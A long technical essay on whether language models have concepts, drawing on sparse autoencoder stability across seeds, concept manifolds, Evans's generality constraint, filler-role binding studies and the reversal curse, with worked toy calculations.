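A random seed determines a sparse autoencoder's starting weights. If its dictionary of features lists what is in the model, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the seed.

They paired the entries of the two dictionaries to maximize their average similarity. An entry counted as shared if the encoder's lists and the decoder's directions both matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia 160M, a small open model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries shared 30%. Among nine Pythia dictionaries trained with different seeds, an average of about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in none of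 the other eight.

Many of the entries that didn't recur were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other dictionary was a poorly defined entry for characters inside longer words. A feature with a clear label may therefore not appear in a second dictionary.

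A feature that one training run finds and another misses might still be real, if each run finds only a sample of the model's features. Larger dictionaries should then find more of those features and overlap more, but Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap shrank as dictionaries grew. Very rare features that only large dictionaries find might explain some of this decline.

Stability across seeds also depends on the type of autoencoder. The low figures come from TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest entries on each token and set the rest to zero. Autoencoders with a penalty on total strength, like the one that produced the bridge feature, were more stable. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries of that type reported that more than 90% of entries recurred. Even so, the bridge feature would be better evidence if it recurred under another seed.

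### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders are meant to prevent absorption. Bussmann and colleagues divide the dictionary into nested parts and train each part to reconstruct the activation without the entries outside it. The loss is the sum of the parts' reconstruction errors.

In the toy case, suppose the smallest part contains only the women's-names entry. If that entry is active on "Lily" at strength 1, the part reconstructs (1, 1) as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. If the entry is inactive, the reconstruction is (0, 0) and the error is 2. Absorption now adds 1 to the loss on every "Lily" and reduces the penalty by only 0.06.

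On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active entries per token, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for a standard dictionary. It also needed only one entry for each first letter, while the standard dictionary used three on average. However, it explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70%, against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

A dictionary with nested parts represents general features more faithfully, but it is not necessarily closer to a unique set of features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the method does not guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity. The researcher also chooses the sizes of the nested parts, which partly determines how general the general features are.

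### Features that lie on a curve

Every autoencoder's design also builds in assumptions about how the model arranges its features. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), autoencoders that apply a threshold to each entry separately suit features that a flat boundary can separate from everything else, while TopK autoencoders suit features that differ in angle and occupy the same number of dimensions. For example, if "warm" and "hot" lay in the same direction from the origin but at different distances, an encoder that sorts activations by angle would tend to group them. If the model arranges features in a way that doesn't fit an autoencoder's assumptions, the autoencoder can miss them entirely.

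In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when a model represents a range of values along a low-dimensional curved shape, which they call a "manifold". In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for temperatures, years and colours form other smooth shapes. The model seems to use these shapes, because gradually moving the activation from Wednesday to Thursday smoothly changed the model's word probabilities.

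Different dictionaries can cover the same loop. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and one dictionary has entries for Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday. It can reconstruct Tuesday by activating Monday and Wednesday at a strength of about 0.8 each, because Tuesday lies midway between them. Another dictionary might have entries for Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday and Sunday, and reconstruct Monday from Sunday and Tuesday. Both reconstruct the whole week, though they share only the Sunday entry. Which days have their own entries depends on the dictionary and corresponds to nothing in the model.

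Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on Llama and found that each dictionary entry covered part of a curve, with considerable overlap between entries. None of the autoencoders captured a curve with a small, fixed group of entries. For the curve representing calendar years, most dictionaries had some entries for the last digit, which became active every ten years, and others for the decade. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains much of the difference between dictionaries trained with different random seeds, since different ways of covering a curve can be equally good.

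The explanation is plausible for days and years. It applies less clearly to country names in Supreme Court citations, and the team chose its examples because they vary continuously. If the explanation does hold widely, a group of entries is a better candidate for a unit than a single entry. The team grouped entries that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, and recovered temperature, colour and political bias without labels. They regard the method as a stopgap, because entries that respond to several things at once blur the groups.

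These findings count against the strong feature hypothesis. This hypothesis adds to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis the claim that each direction has its own meaning, so a complete enough dictionary would fully describe what the network represents. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. They add that this seems to presuppose a single objective decomposition. But in the days-of-the-week example, what a dictionary entry stands for depends on which parts of the circle the other entries cover, so it has no meaning of its own. A list of single entries could therefore omit something that the model represents.

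### Do features add up to word meanings?

Even if a dictionary is stable, its features might not be the parts from which a model builds meanings. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) examines what he calls the feature composition view, on which a word's meaning in a language model is a combination of features. The meaning of "king" might combine the features masculine, royal and leader. In a sentence about a child's toy lion, the model would remove ferocious from the representation of "lion" and add cuddly.

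A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding features together, but Grindrod argues that this doesn't make the features parts of the activation's meaning. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips will be alike, and we can combine them to form a great many words. The strips are parts of the printed words, but we can't learn what the words mean from them.

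The analogy shows that the view need not be true, but it leaves out some evidence for it. Nobody could write a sensible label for a strip of paper, while many features have labels that predict when they are active and what happens when someone increases their activation. Grindrod accepts that this is suggestive and therefore examines what the features are.

The word "growing" in the opening of *Moby-Dick* ("Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth") is a favourable case, because only four features contribute noticeably. One is for forms of "grow", one for the ending "-ing", one for words near "me" or "myself", and one for verbs to do with the body. The "grow" feature accounts for nearly all of the word's meaning. But a random sample of 25 features from Gemma included salt, air-conditioning systems, sports injuries and a keyword used in computer code, which are far too specific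 to be elements that other meanings are built from. Matryoshka dictionaries, which group features by how general they are, didn't clearly help. One feature in the most general group concerned error handling in a particular kind of software, while the least general group had one for the word "the".

Grindrod also takes up an objection by Fodor, who came to reject the idea that most word meanings have parts. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, that other part should be a meaning on its own. But nothing could fit that meaning without being coloured, so the part "coloured" seems to add nothing. Features raise a further difficulty because they come in degrees, and it is hard to know what a king with the "royal" feature at half its usual strength would be.

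Grindrod prefers holism, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to one another. In a language model, words with similar meanings lie close together. Grindrod proposes treating features as further items in the same network, on a par with words. Directions form a continuum, so there is always a third between any two, but there is presumably no meaning halfway between salt and air conditioning. He therefore suggests that only some directions are meaningful.

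This argument is about whether features are the *parts* of meanings, and a feature could be a concept without being such a part. Fodor thought that most concepts have no parts, and on his view a feature for salt need not help compose anything else. The argument still undermines the inference from "the dictionary rebuilds the activation from these entries" to "the model thinks with these entries".

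### Does a concept need a fixed grain?

A defender of features can point out that human concepts don't form a fixed set either. A birdwatcher sees a chiffchaff or a willow warbler where most people see a small brown bird, and it would be odd to ask which of them has the canonical set of concepts. If people can have concepts without a canonical set, the lack of one can't show that networks have no concepts.

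This seems a good answer to splitting but not to absorption, because someone who learns to recognise chiffchaffs still counts them as birds. It doesn't answer the results on seeds either. The birdwatcher's finer distinctions are his or her own, and show up in what he or she says and notices. Two dictionaries trained on one model with different seeds are more like two linguists' lists of the words that one speaker knows. Neither list has to be wrong, but if they differ, finding out which distinctions the speaker makes requires studying the speaker.

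The causal effects of features are real however one describes them, which limits their value as evidence for any one description. In the toy case from the start of the report, the activation (3, 4) is equally a strength of 3 on French and 4 on legal text, or a strength of 5 on a single entry for French legal text with the direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding (3, 4) to an activation changes the output in the same way under either description. Similarly, switching off the "short" entry changed Gemma's answers, but the change came from the part of the entry shared with other S words.

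What the later layers do can favour one description over the other. Suppose the next layer computes

output = 2 × (first neuron) + 3 × (second neuron)

French text at (3, 0) gives 6, legal text at (0, 4) gives 12, and French legal text gives 18, the sum of the two. The network does nothing with the combination that it doesn't already do with the parts. Now suppose that the next layer computes

output = ReLU(0.6 × (first neuron) + 0.8 × (second neuron) − 4)

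French text gives ReLU(1.8 − 4) = 0, legal text gives ReLU(3.2 − 4) = 0, and French legal text gives ReLU(5 − 4) = 1. The network responds only when the text is both French and legal, which is a reason to treat French legal text as a unit regardless of whether a sparse autoencoder's dictionary includes it.

A researcher could look for the same pattern in a real model. For the bridge feature, they would raise the directions for suspension bridges, San Francisco and famous landmarks, separately and together, at strengths that occur in ordinary text. They would then check whether the later layers respond to the bridge direction in a way that the sum of the separate effects doesn't predict.

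## Can features be recombined as freely as the generality constraint demands?

Anyone who can think that the bridge is orange and that the soup is cold can also think that the bridge is cold and that the soup is orange. Nobody has to learn the last two thoughts separately, because they have the same parts as the first two. Gareth Evans (1982) called this idea the generality constraint, and wrote that whoever can think that a is F must have "the conceptual resources for entertaining the thought that a is G", for every property G they have a concept of.

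Evans pictured a thought as the meeting point of two series of thoughts. The thought that the bridge is orange belongs to one series about the bridge (it is orange, it is cold, it is old) and another about being orange (the bridge is, the soup is, the cat is). Suppose a creature has a state that occurs whenever it sees an orange bridge, but it can't think anything else about the bridge or think of anything else as orange. On Evans's view, its state has no parts corresponding to BRIDGE and ORANGE, however reliably it occurs. A neural network feature could likewise be very accurate and still lack such parts.

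### What the constraint requires

The generality constraint is too loosely worded to serve as a test. In *Varieties of the generality constraint*, Clapp and Duhau identify three notions in it that need interpreting: ability, entertaining a thought, and the range of substitutions.

Whether someone has an ability depends on what they would do under certain conditions, which may be more or less like their actual ones. On the linguist Noam Chomsky's generous notion of competence, speakers know a grammar that would in principle let them form sentences of any length, although limits of memory and attention stop them in practice. To judge a language model's abilities, we would have to decide whether it may write out intermediate steps before answering or must answer in a single pass.

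Entertaining a thought might require only recognising that a sentence is grammatical, or it might require knowing what the world would have to be like for the thought to be true. Clapp and Duhau adapt an example from the philosopher John Searle to show how much the difference matters. Most people have a fair idea of what would make "Obama passed the health care bill" true. "The health care bill passed Obama" is equally grammatical, but without some special context it is hard to say what would make it true. On the second, stricter reading, ordinary adults may therefore not satisfy the generality constraint.

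The constraint can also require a wide or narrow range of substitutions. Evans required every one, but in a footnote he limited them to predicates that suit the category of the subject, so someone who can think "Two is prime" need not be able to think "Caesar is prime". The philosopher Elisabeth Camp has argued against such limits because people understand these odd sentences and can reason from them. Someone told that Caesar is prime could at least infer that not every prime is a number. Evans also allowed that the constraint might be an ideal that our actual thinking only approximates.

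Probably no one satisfies the constraint if all three notions are read strictly, but almost anything does if they are all read loosely. *The generality of particular thought* argues against Evans's strong version and for a weaker one, which requires a thinker to be able to think only some reasonable range of the other thoughts.

Whether bees have concepts may depend on whether the constraint is read strongly or weakly. A bee may be able to represent that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive, and that the brood chamber is above it, but not that there is nectar 200 metres north of the brood chamber. It navigates by the sun outside the hive and by gravity and smell in the dark inside, and it may have no way to combine the two. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who gives this example, thinks a strong version would probably deny concepts to most animals. Carruthers (2012) concludes that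 the well-motivated versions are weaker, and that invertebrates meet them.

Clapp and Duhau argue instead that if the bee has two separate systems of representation, each with its own grammar, then the mixed thought isn't well formed in either. So the bee's inability to think it is no more a failure than a person's inability to think "John John the girl".

Requiring recombination only within a single system seems too generous as a test for concepts, because any failure to combine two states could be excused by assigning them to different systems. A language model that could apply "cold" to soup but not to bridges would pass if we said that food and architecture had separate grammars.

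### Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a closely related idea against neural networks in 1988. They called a mind systematic if its ability to have some thoughts is intrinsically connected to its ability to have certain others. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They explained that the two thoughts, like the two sentences, have the same constituents in a different arrangement. Their requirement is narrower than Evans's because it only concerns rearranging the parts of a single thought. They also presented systematicity as a fact about minds that a theory has to explain, whereas Evans imposed his constraint on theories of thought.

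Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that neural networks could not explain the systematicity of thought. As Millière and Buckner summarise the dilemma, a network either fails to be systematic or succeeds by implementing a classical system of symbols, in which case the symbols explain its systematicity.

Clapp and Duhau find a gap in the argument. We can check whether a student is systematic in Spanish because the grammar of Spanish doesn't depend on the student. But a creature's own competence determines the grammar of its inner language. That language might be like a phrase book, a list of whole sentences without parts. Its grammar would then permit no rearrangements, so the creature would trivially understand every permitted rearrangement even though its thoughts had no constituents.

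The bee and phrase book examples suggest that a test for features should fix the required combinations in advance, independently of the model. A researcher could choose twenty English nouns and twenty predicates, form all 400 sentences, including the strange ones, and test whether the model treats each thing described as having the stated property. This should require more than accepting the sentence as grammatical. Given "The soup is orange," for example, the model should predict that the soup matches a carrot in color.

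A model might pass a recombination test by memorizing enough combinations, even if its activations had no reusable parts. Or its activations might have reusable parts that don't match the features in a researcher's dictionary. These possibilities need separate evidence.

### Do a model's outputs recombine?

A current chatbot will readily describe Shea's skiing crab in a graduation gown. But models are trained on trillions of words, so it is hard to rule out that their training data included something similar. Researchers therefore build small artificial datasets to control what a network is trained on. For example, they might include the word "hedgehog" in training only as the subject of a sentence, then test the network on sentences where it is the object.

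In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found that networks often made errors on tests of this sort. According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers now get nearly all such cases right when known words fill familiar grammatical structures. They do far worse when the structure is new. In one set of tests, they failed almost completely on phrases nested more deeply than any in training, and on phrases that modified a subject when training had included them only with objects. Later work traced some of these failures to incidental details of the benchmark's answer format, and performance improved significantly once the researchers removed those details.

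Evans's constraint mainly concerns the easier case, where one part of a thought changes and the structure stays the same, as in moving from "the bridge is orange" to "the bridge is cold". Failures with deeper nesting count against the claim that models can form indefinitely complex thoughts, but a creature that only ever had simple thoughts could still satisfy the constraint.

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni improved performance another way, by training a transformer on a long series of small invented languages so that it learned to work out the rules of a new one from a few examples. It matched people's accuracy on new instructions and made similar errors. Critics replied that it still failed on trivial variations and could not handle more repetitions than its training had included. How much these failures count against the model depends on the standard. A system of symbols with explicit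 rules would never make such errors, but people make some errors of this general kind, and Evans conceded that human thinking only approximates his ideal.

### Why adding features is not enough

A network's outputs alone don't show how it produces them. The simplest proposal is that it adds up the directions for whatever the input mentions, and there is some evidence for this in image networks. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) found that a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball added up to roughly its activation for a picture containing both. The same held for photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together. Subtracting the activation for a ball from the one for a pink ball, then adding the difference to the activation for an elephant, gave approximately the activation for a pink elephant.

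This looks like what Evans asked for, since a single "pink" direction combines with balls and elephants alike. But addition ignores order. Let the direction for "dog" be (1, 2), for "man" (3, 1) and for "bites" (0, 1). Then

dog bites man: (1, 2) + (0, 1) + (3, 1) = (4, 4)

man bites dog: (3, 1) + (0, 1) + (1, 2) = (4, 4)

A network that stored only the sum would not record who had bitten whom. It would also fail to distinguish a pink elephant with a grey ball from a grey elephant with a pink ball, because both give the same sum. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, and Klindt and colleagues acknowledge it as an open challenge for their account.

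Binding matters for the generality constraint because thinking that the bridge is cold requires more than having the concepts BRIDGE and COLD active together. Someone standing on a warm bridge with a cold drink can have both concepts in mind without thinking that the bridge is cold.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990. Each element of a structure (a filler) and each position it can occupy (a role) has its own list of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives a table called their tensor product. We then add the tables for all the filler–role pairs.

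Let the role of biter be (1, 0) and the role of bitten be (0, 1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out. For "dog bites man", the dog as biter gives a table with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the man as bitten gives one with rows (0, 3) and (0, 1). Adding them gives

dog bites man: (1, 3), (2, 1)

and swapping the two animals gives

man bites dog: (3, 1), (1, 2)

The tables now differ. We can find out who did the biting by multiplying each row by the biter role entry by entry and adding the results. For the first sentence this gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1 and 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, and (1, 2) is the vector for the dog.

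These roles put the biter in one column and the bitten in the other, but the method also works when each column mixes the two. If the biter's role is (0.6, 0.8) and the bitten's is (0.8, −0.6), the first sentence has the rows (3, −1) and (2, 1). Every number now depends on both the dog and the man, yet the same procedure with the new biter role still returns (1, 2).

Transformers have another option because they keep a separate activation for each token. Millière and Buckner report Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt's finding that language models attach matching tags, called binding IDs, to things and their attributes. Given a green square and a blue circle, a model could add one tag to the activations for "green" and "square" and another to those for "blue" and "circle". To answer a question about the circle's colour, later layers can retrieve the colour with the circle's tag. Adding is enough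 here only because the activations stay separate. If the model summed all four tagged activations, the pairing would be lost again.

### Evidence that language models bind fillers to roles

The largest study of binding so far is *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, August 2026). It tested whether networks not designed to use tensor products develop activations with this structure anyway.

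They began with a guess about the fillers and roles in some type of input, such as the subject, verb and object of a sentence. They then fitted an equation to the network's activations. The equation assigns a list of numbers to each filler and each role, adds up the tensor products of the fillers with their roles, and stretches and shifts the result to match the activations as closely as possible. They then replaced the activations with the equation's values and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. This may not work, since the equation is much simpler than the network.

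The researchers worked mostly with GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of computer code, and three ways of rewriting a sentence, such as turning it into the passive. At every layer, they replaced the activations for the whole variable part of the input with ones computed from an equation. The most successful equation treated each token's activation as holding that token and all earlier ones, each bound to a task-specific role, such as the adjective that modifies the object. With these replacements, the model did almost as well as with its own activations, and its largest loss of accuracy was 2.36%, in arithmetic. An equation that gave every word the same role, and so recorded the words but not their arrangement, did worse on all six tasks.

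The researchers also edited the separate parts, because accurate substitutes don't show that the model uses them. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the table for "polite" as a modifier of the object and added the one for "polite" as a modifier of the subject. The model then behaved as if the economists had been the polite ones. Moving adjectives this way succeeded 98% of the time, and the average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%. These edits come close to moving along one of Evans's series, in which "polite" stays the same while the thing it applies to changes.

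But a network might have learned "polite economists" and "polite tourists" as two unrelated units. McCoy and colleagues tested for this by leaving out certain pairs when they fitted the equation. For example, the data might include "scientist" as an object but never as a subject. If the network stored each pairing as a separate unit, the equation would provide no basis for predicting the missing pairs. With three pairs missing, the best strategy would be to assign the three leftover words to the three empty positions at random, which gets all three right one time in six. The equations did much better than this for nearly every network, including seven language models whose activations the team examined at the full stops that end sentences and lists. Among GPT-OSS's six tasks, arithmetic was the only exception.

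This is the strongest evidence so far that something inside a language model recombines as the generality constraint requires, but it has limits. The researchers supplied the roles and chose tasks with neat, predictable structure. Their method can't distinguish tensor products from several related ways of binding, and the equation may contain distinctions that the network doesn't make. The kind of structure also varied. At the full stops, complex sentences seemed to be stored mainly by word order and hardly by grammar, whereas the edits in GPT-OSS's rewriting tasks worked only when they respected grammatical structure.

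The study also supports an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. The researchers trained a separate network to recover a complex sentence from GPT-OSS's activation at the full stop. It recovered 71% of sentences from the model's own middle-layer activations and 96% from the values given by the researchers' equation, even though it had been trained only on the model's activations. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the model contains an imperfect form of a symbolic structure, which the equation cleans up. On this view, networks do implement symbols, but only approximately. That would fit Evans's remark about an ideal rather well.

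### Is success on unusual combinations a general capacity?

A sceptic can accept all this and still object that models only do well on inputs close to their training data. Statisticians call this interpolation, as opposed to extrapolation into regions where data is sparse or absent. Millière and Buckner describe this objection as the more sophisticated form of the claim that models merely match patterns, and note that small changes to a problem's wording can make performance collapse.

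The sceptic claims that a model treats a purple walrus much as it treated purple seals in training, not that it looks combinations up. With 10,000 nouns and 5,000 verbs, there are 500 billion ways to fill a subject, a verb and an object. Giving each noun one of 5,000 adjectives raises the number to more than 10 billion billion, so a few trillion words of training text can't contain most combinations.

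Whether that is an objection depends on how the model does it. If "purple" makes the same contribution in every combination, then the model can handle the walrus because it has a reusable part, which is what Evans described, even if we call it interpolation. If the model instead relies on the resemblance between whole phrases, it should do worse as the phrases become stranger, and it should go wrong where a familiar phrase suggests a different answer. For example, if a man bites a dog and the model is asked who needs a bandage, a model that relied on associations between "man", "dog" and "bite" would probably choose the man instead of the dog.

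Errors on such questions would need careful interpretation, because people make them too. The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira found that people often misjudge who did what in sentences such as "the dog was bitten by the man", but nobody concludes from this that they lack the concept of biting. The more important test is whether the errors disappear when the person has time to think, and researchers can run the same test on a model by letting it write out its reasoning.

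The missing-pairs experiment helps here, because it shows that GPT-OSS's activations for different combinations are built in the same way. But although the equation was fitted without "scientist" as a subject, the model's training text surely included many examples. McCoy and colleagues point out that a network might develop an orderly representation only for the combinations in its training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older program that stores a list of numbers for each word. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen", so the lists have a compositional structure. If the training text had never included "queen", however, word2vec would have had no sensible list for it, because the structure comes from training on each word and the program can't use it to fill a gap.

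A transformer computes its activations instead of looking them up, so it may be better able to handle combinations missing from its training data. Researchers could train a model on text in which a few hundred common nouns never occur as subjects, then fit the equation and test the model's outputs on sentences where those nouns are subjects. If both succeeded, the objection that the model has only learned familiar combinations would be much weaker. Success is uncertain because of the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned a fact in one order fails to produce it in the other.

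### What happens to binding in a feature dictionary

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction is also a sum, so it has the same difficulty with "dog bites man". If an activation represents the whole sentence, entries for "dog", "bites" and "man" can't reconstruct it correctly. The dictionary needs separate entries for the dog as biter and the dog as bitten.

In the toy example, the table for the dog as biter, written out as a list, is (1, 0, 2, 0), and the table for the dog as bitten is (0, 1, 0, 2). These directions are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. The man as biter is (3, 0, 1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the dog as biter. In a dictionary, the two entries for the dog would therefore look unrelated, and the entry for the dog as biter would most resemble the one for the man as biter. The network in the example represents the dog in the same way in both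 roles, but no dictionary entry corresponds to that shared representation. This is the opposite of the French legal text case, where one entry combined two things that the network may keep apart.

Real dictionaries probably capture some of this. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-OSS keeps the identity of a word mostly at the word's own token. Editing only that token's activation changed which word the model acted on almost as well as editing every token did. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge could therefore be active at the word "bridge" whether the bridge is the subject or the object. But editing only a word's own token was considerably less successful at changing the word's role, because the model spreads information about structure over many tokens. An entry that is active at one token might thus be a fair candidate for the reusable part of a concept, but be little help in working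 out what the model attributes to it.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether entries can be combined without disturbing each other. They generated about 383,000 sentences from a grammar, controlling voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment and subject area. They trained several types of sparse autoencoder on activations from two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and looked for the entries that tracked each property.

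The entries looked good by the usual correlational measures. Most responded to only one property, although each property was spread over many entries, and probes kept getting more accurate until they had access to at least ten entries. The researchers then steered the models by fixing the most influential entry for each property at five times its highest value, and used probes on the final layer to measure what changed. The intended property usually changed, but so did others that should have been unaffected.

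Mueller and colleagues summarised this by dividing the size of the intended change by the total size of the changes in the other properties. In most of their settings the average score was between 0.25 and 0.33, so the unintended changes together were three to four times as large as the intended one. This total covers every value of the three other properties, so any single side effect may still have been smaller than the intended change. Steering was much more selective in a few cases. The probes didn't confuse the four properties, which suggests that the model keeps them distinguishable even when steering one changes the others.

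When the researchers steered two entries together, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. Predictions from the separate effects explained 93% to 100% of the variation. The entries therefore don't interfere with each other, even though each has side effects.

Side effects don't necessarily violate the generality constraint, which requires that a thinker be able to combine concepts freely but allows associations between them. Someone who thinks of dragons may be more inclined to think of fantasy, but can still think of one in a science report. Suppose that raising the entry for past tense moves tense by 2 and sentiment by −1, and that raising the entry for positive sentiment moves sentiment by 2 and leaves tense alone. Raising the first fully and the second by half changes tense by 2 and leaves sentiment unchanged. If effects add up and scale with strength,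 side effects can be cancelled like this, and every combination of the properties remains available.

The experiment's bigger limitation as evidence about concepts is that tense, voice, sentiment and subject area all belong to a sentence as a whole, so the models never had to attach a property to one thing and not another. Four properties, two small models and one artificial grammar are also a narrow base of evidence, as the researchers acknowledge.

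A test closer to Evans's condition would use a sentence about two people, such as "The economist met the tourist". Researchers would raise an entry for politeness at the token for one of them and ask the model which of the two was polite. They would repeat this with many nouns and properties, including odd pairings such as a polite bridge. If the model named the right one each time, the entry would be working as a predicate. If raising the entry only made the model more likely to mention politeness, the entry would be closer to a topic. The results for GPT-OSS suggest that changing an entry at a single token may not be enough, since reliably moving an adjective from one noun to another required changes at several tokens.

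## Does the reversal curse show that models lack concepts?

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can normally also say who the first woman in space was. A language model often can't if every training sentence stating this fact put Tereshkova's name first. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). If a model had the relevant concepts and could combine them freely, their order in the training text should hardly matter, so the curse looks like evidence that the model lacks those concepts.

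### Invented celebrities

To control what a model had learned, Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3, continuing its training on a small set of new documents. Thirty facts always appeared with the name first and another thirty with the description first, each in 30 different wordings. A further thirty appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed.

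When a question followed the order used in training, the largest GPT-3 was right 96.7% of the time for facts with the description first and 50.0% for facts with the name first. The second score is lower partly because answers had to match exactly, which is harder for a description than for a name. When a question reversed the order, the scores fell to 0.1% for description-first facts and 0.0% for name-first facts.

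A model might still have learned something about the right name without ranking it first. The researchers compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set, in three runs for each of four sizes of GPT-3. None of the twelve runs showed a significant difference. In eleven of them, the right name was on average slightly less likely than the random one, but the runs used the same 30 facts, so their results are not independent.

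Berglund's team also tested real facts. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time, giving 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it answered correctly for 33% of those pairs. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The researchers call this evidence tentative because they don't know what text GPT-4 learned from. The comparison is also somewhat lopsided, since the second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction.

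The most important result for the question about concepts comes from a control experiment. The researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt containing three worked examples and a statement such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", and asked it to reverse the statement. Every model size scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one.

The model could pass this control by copying the name from the last statement in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, ran a harder version with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They put all the training documents in the prompt and scored the right name against three wrong ones. The model was nearly perfect, but after fine-tuning on the same documents it scored close to zero, because it always preferred the names it had been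 trained to produce.

The advantage of having the facts in the prompt was smaller for sentences about invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", where the model has to change "more" to "less" as well as swap the nouns. According to *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025), GPT-2 prefers the wrong answer when it has to reverse a father–son statement in its prompt. So more capable models learned to reverse facts in the prompt, and the architecture alone doesn't provide that ability.

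### What next-token training stores

A toy model shows how the curse can arise. Suppose a model consists of a table of scores, with a column for each name that can come first and a row for each name that can come next. There are four names and all the scores start at zero, so after any name each of the four has a probability of 0.25. Now train the model for one step, with step size 1, on "Alice's spouse is Bob", ignoring the word for the relation. Gradient descent raises Bob's score in Alice's column by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and lowers the other three by 0.25. It leaves Bob's column alone:

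after "Alice": Alice −0.25, Bob 0.75, Carol −0.25, Dan −0.25

after "Bob": Alice 0, Bob 0, Carol 0, Dan 0

The probability of "Bob" after "Alice" rises to about 0.48, but the probability of "Alice" after "Bob" stays at 0.25, the same as for "Carol" or "Dan". Berglund's team found this pattern when they compared the right name with a random one.

Real models compute the activation for "Bob" with weights that they also use for "Alice", rather than keeping a separate column for each name, so training on one could in principle change what the model does with the other. Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training step on "A is B" may change the activation for A so that it carries information about B. There is no reason for the step to also make the activation for B carry information about A, since it depends only on how well the model predicts B from A. Work they cite on editing stored facts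 supports this, because changing a fact in one direction leaves the other direction unchanged.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains that many facts appear in only one order, even in trillions of tokens of training text, because a few things come up very often and most come up rarely.

A different explanation is that the reversal curse comes from how models represent people and things. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained standard transformers on facts in which each person was a single item with its own learned list of numbers. The models saw facts about one group of people in both directions and facts about another group in only one, and were then tested on the missing directions. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second,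 ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. When each person instead had a two-token name that the models had to predict, the models never got a reversal right.

Wang and Sun conjecture that names cause two problems. First, a transformer recognises a name in its early layers and prepares to write one in its late layers, and nothing forces these two representations of the same person to agree. Bob's column and Bob's row in the toy table are unrelated in the same way. Second, different names activate overlapping hidden units, so learning about one person disturbs the representation of another. If two names produce the hidden activations (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), a training step on both moves the first person's representation two parts in the direction that corrects it and one part in the direction that corrects the second person's.

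In support of this, Wang and Sun had models predict representations of people instead of the tokens of their names, and the models then learned to reverse facts. The models did worse when they had more layers or when more people shared parts of their names. The design worked because Wang and Sun knew in advance where in the network the representations of people would be, which they say is a lot of human help.

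### Remedies, and what they change

The most obvious remedy is to train on both orders. Golovneva and colleagues reversed their training text while keeping chosen pieces, such as names, intact, and trained on both versions. This gave far better results on reversal tasks than ordinary training with the same amount of computation. Lampinen's team had a language model write rephrasings and reversals of the fine-tuning documents and added them to the training data, which raised performance about as much as putting the documents in the prompt.

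Another approach changes the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, a model whose training objective lets it use text on both sides of a gap. On one reversal task, GLM was right about 80% of the time, while Llama was never right. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

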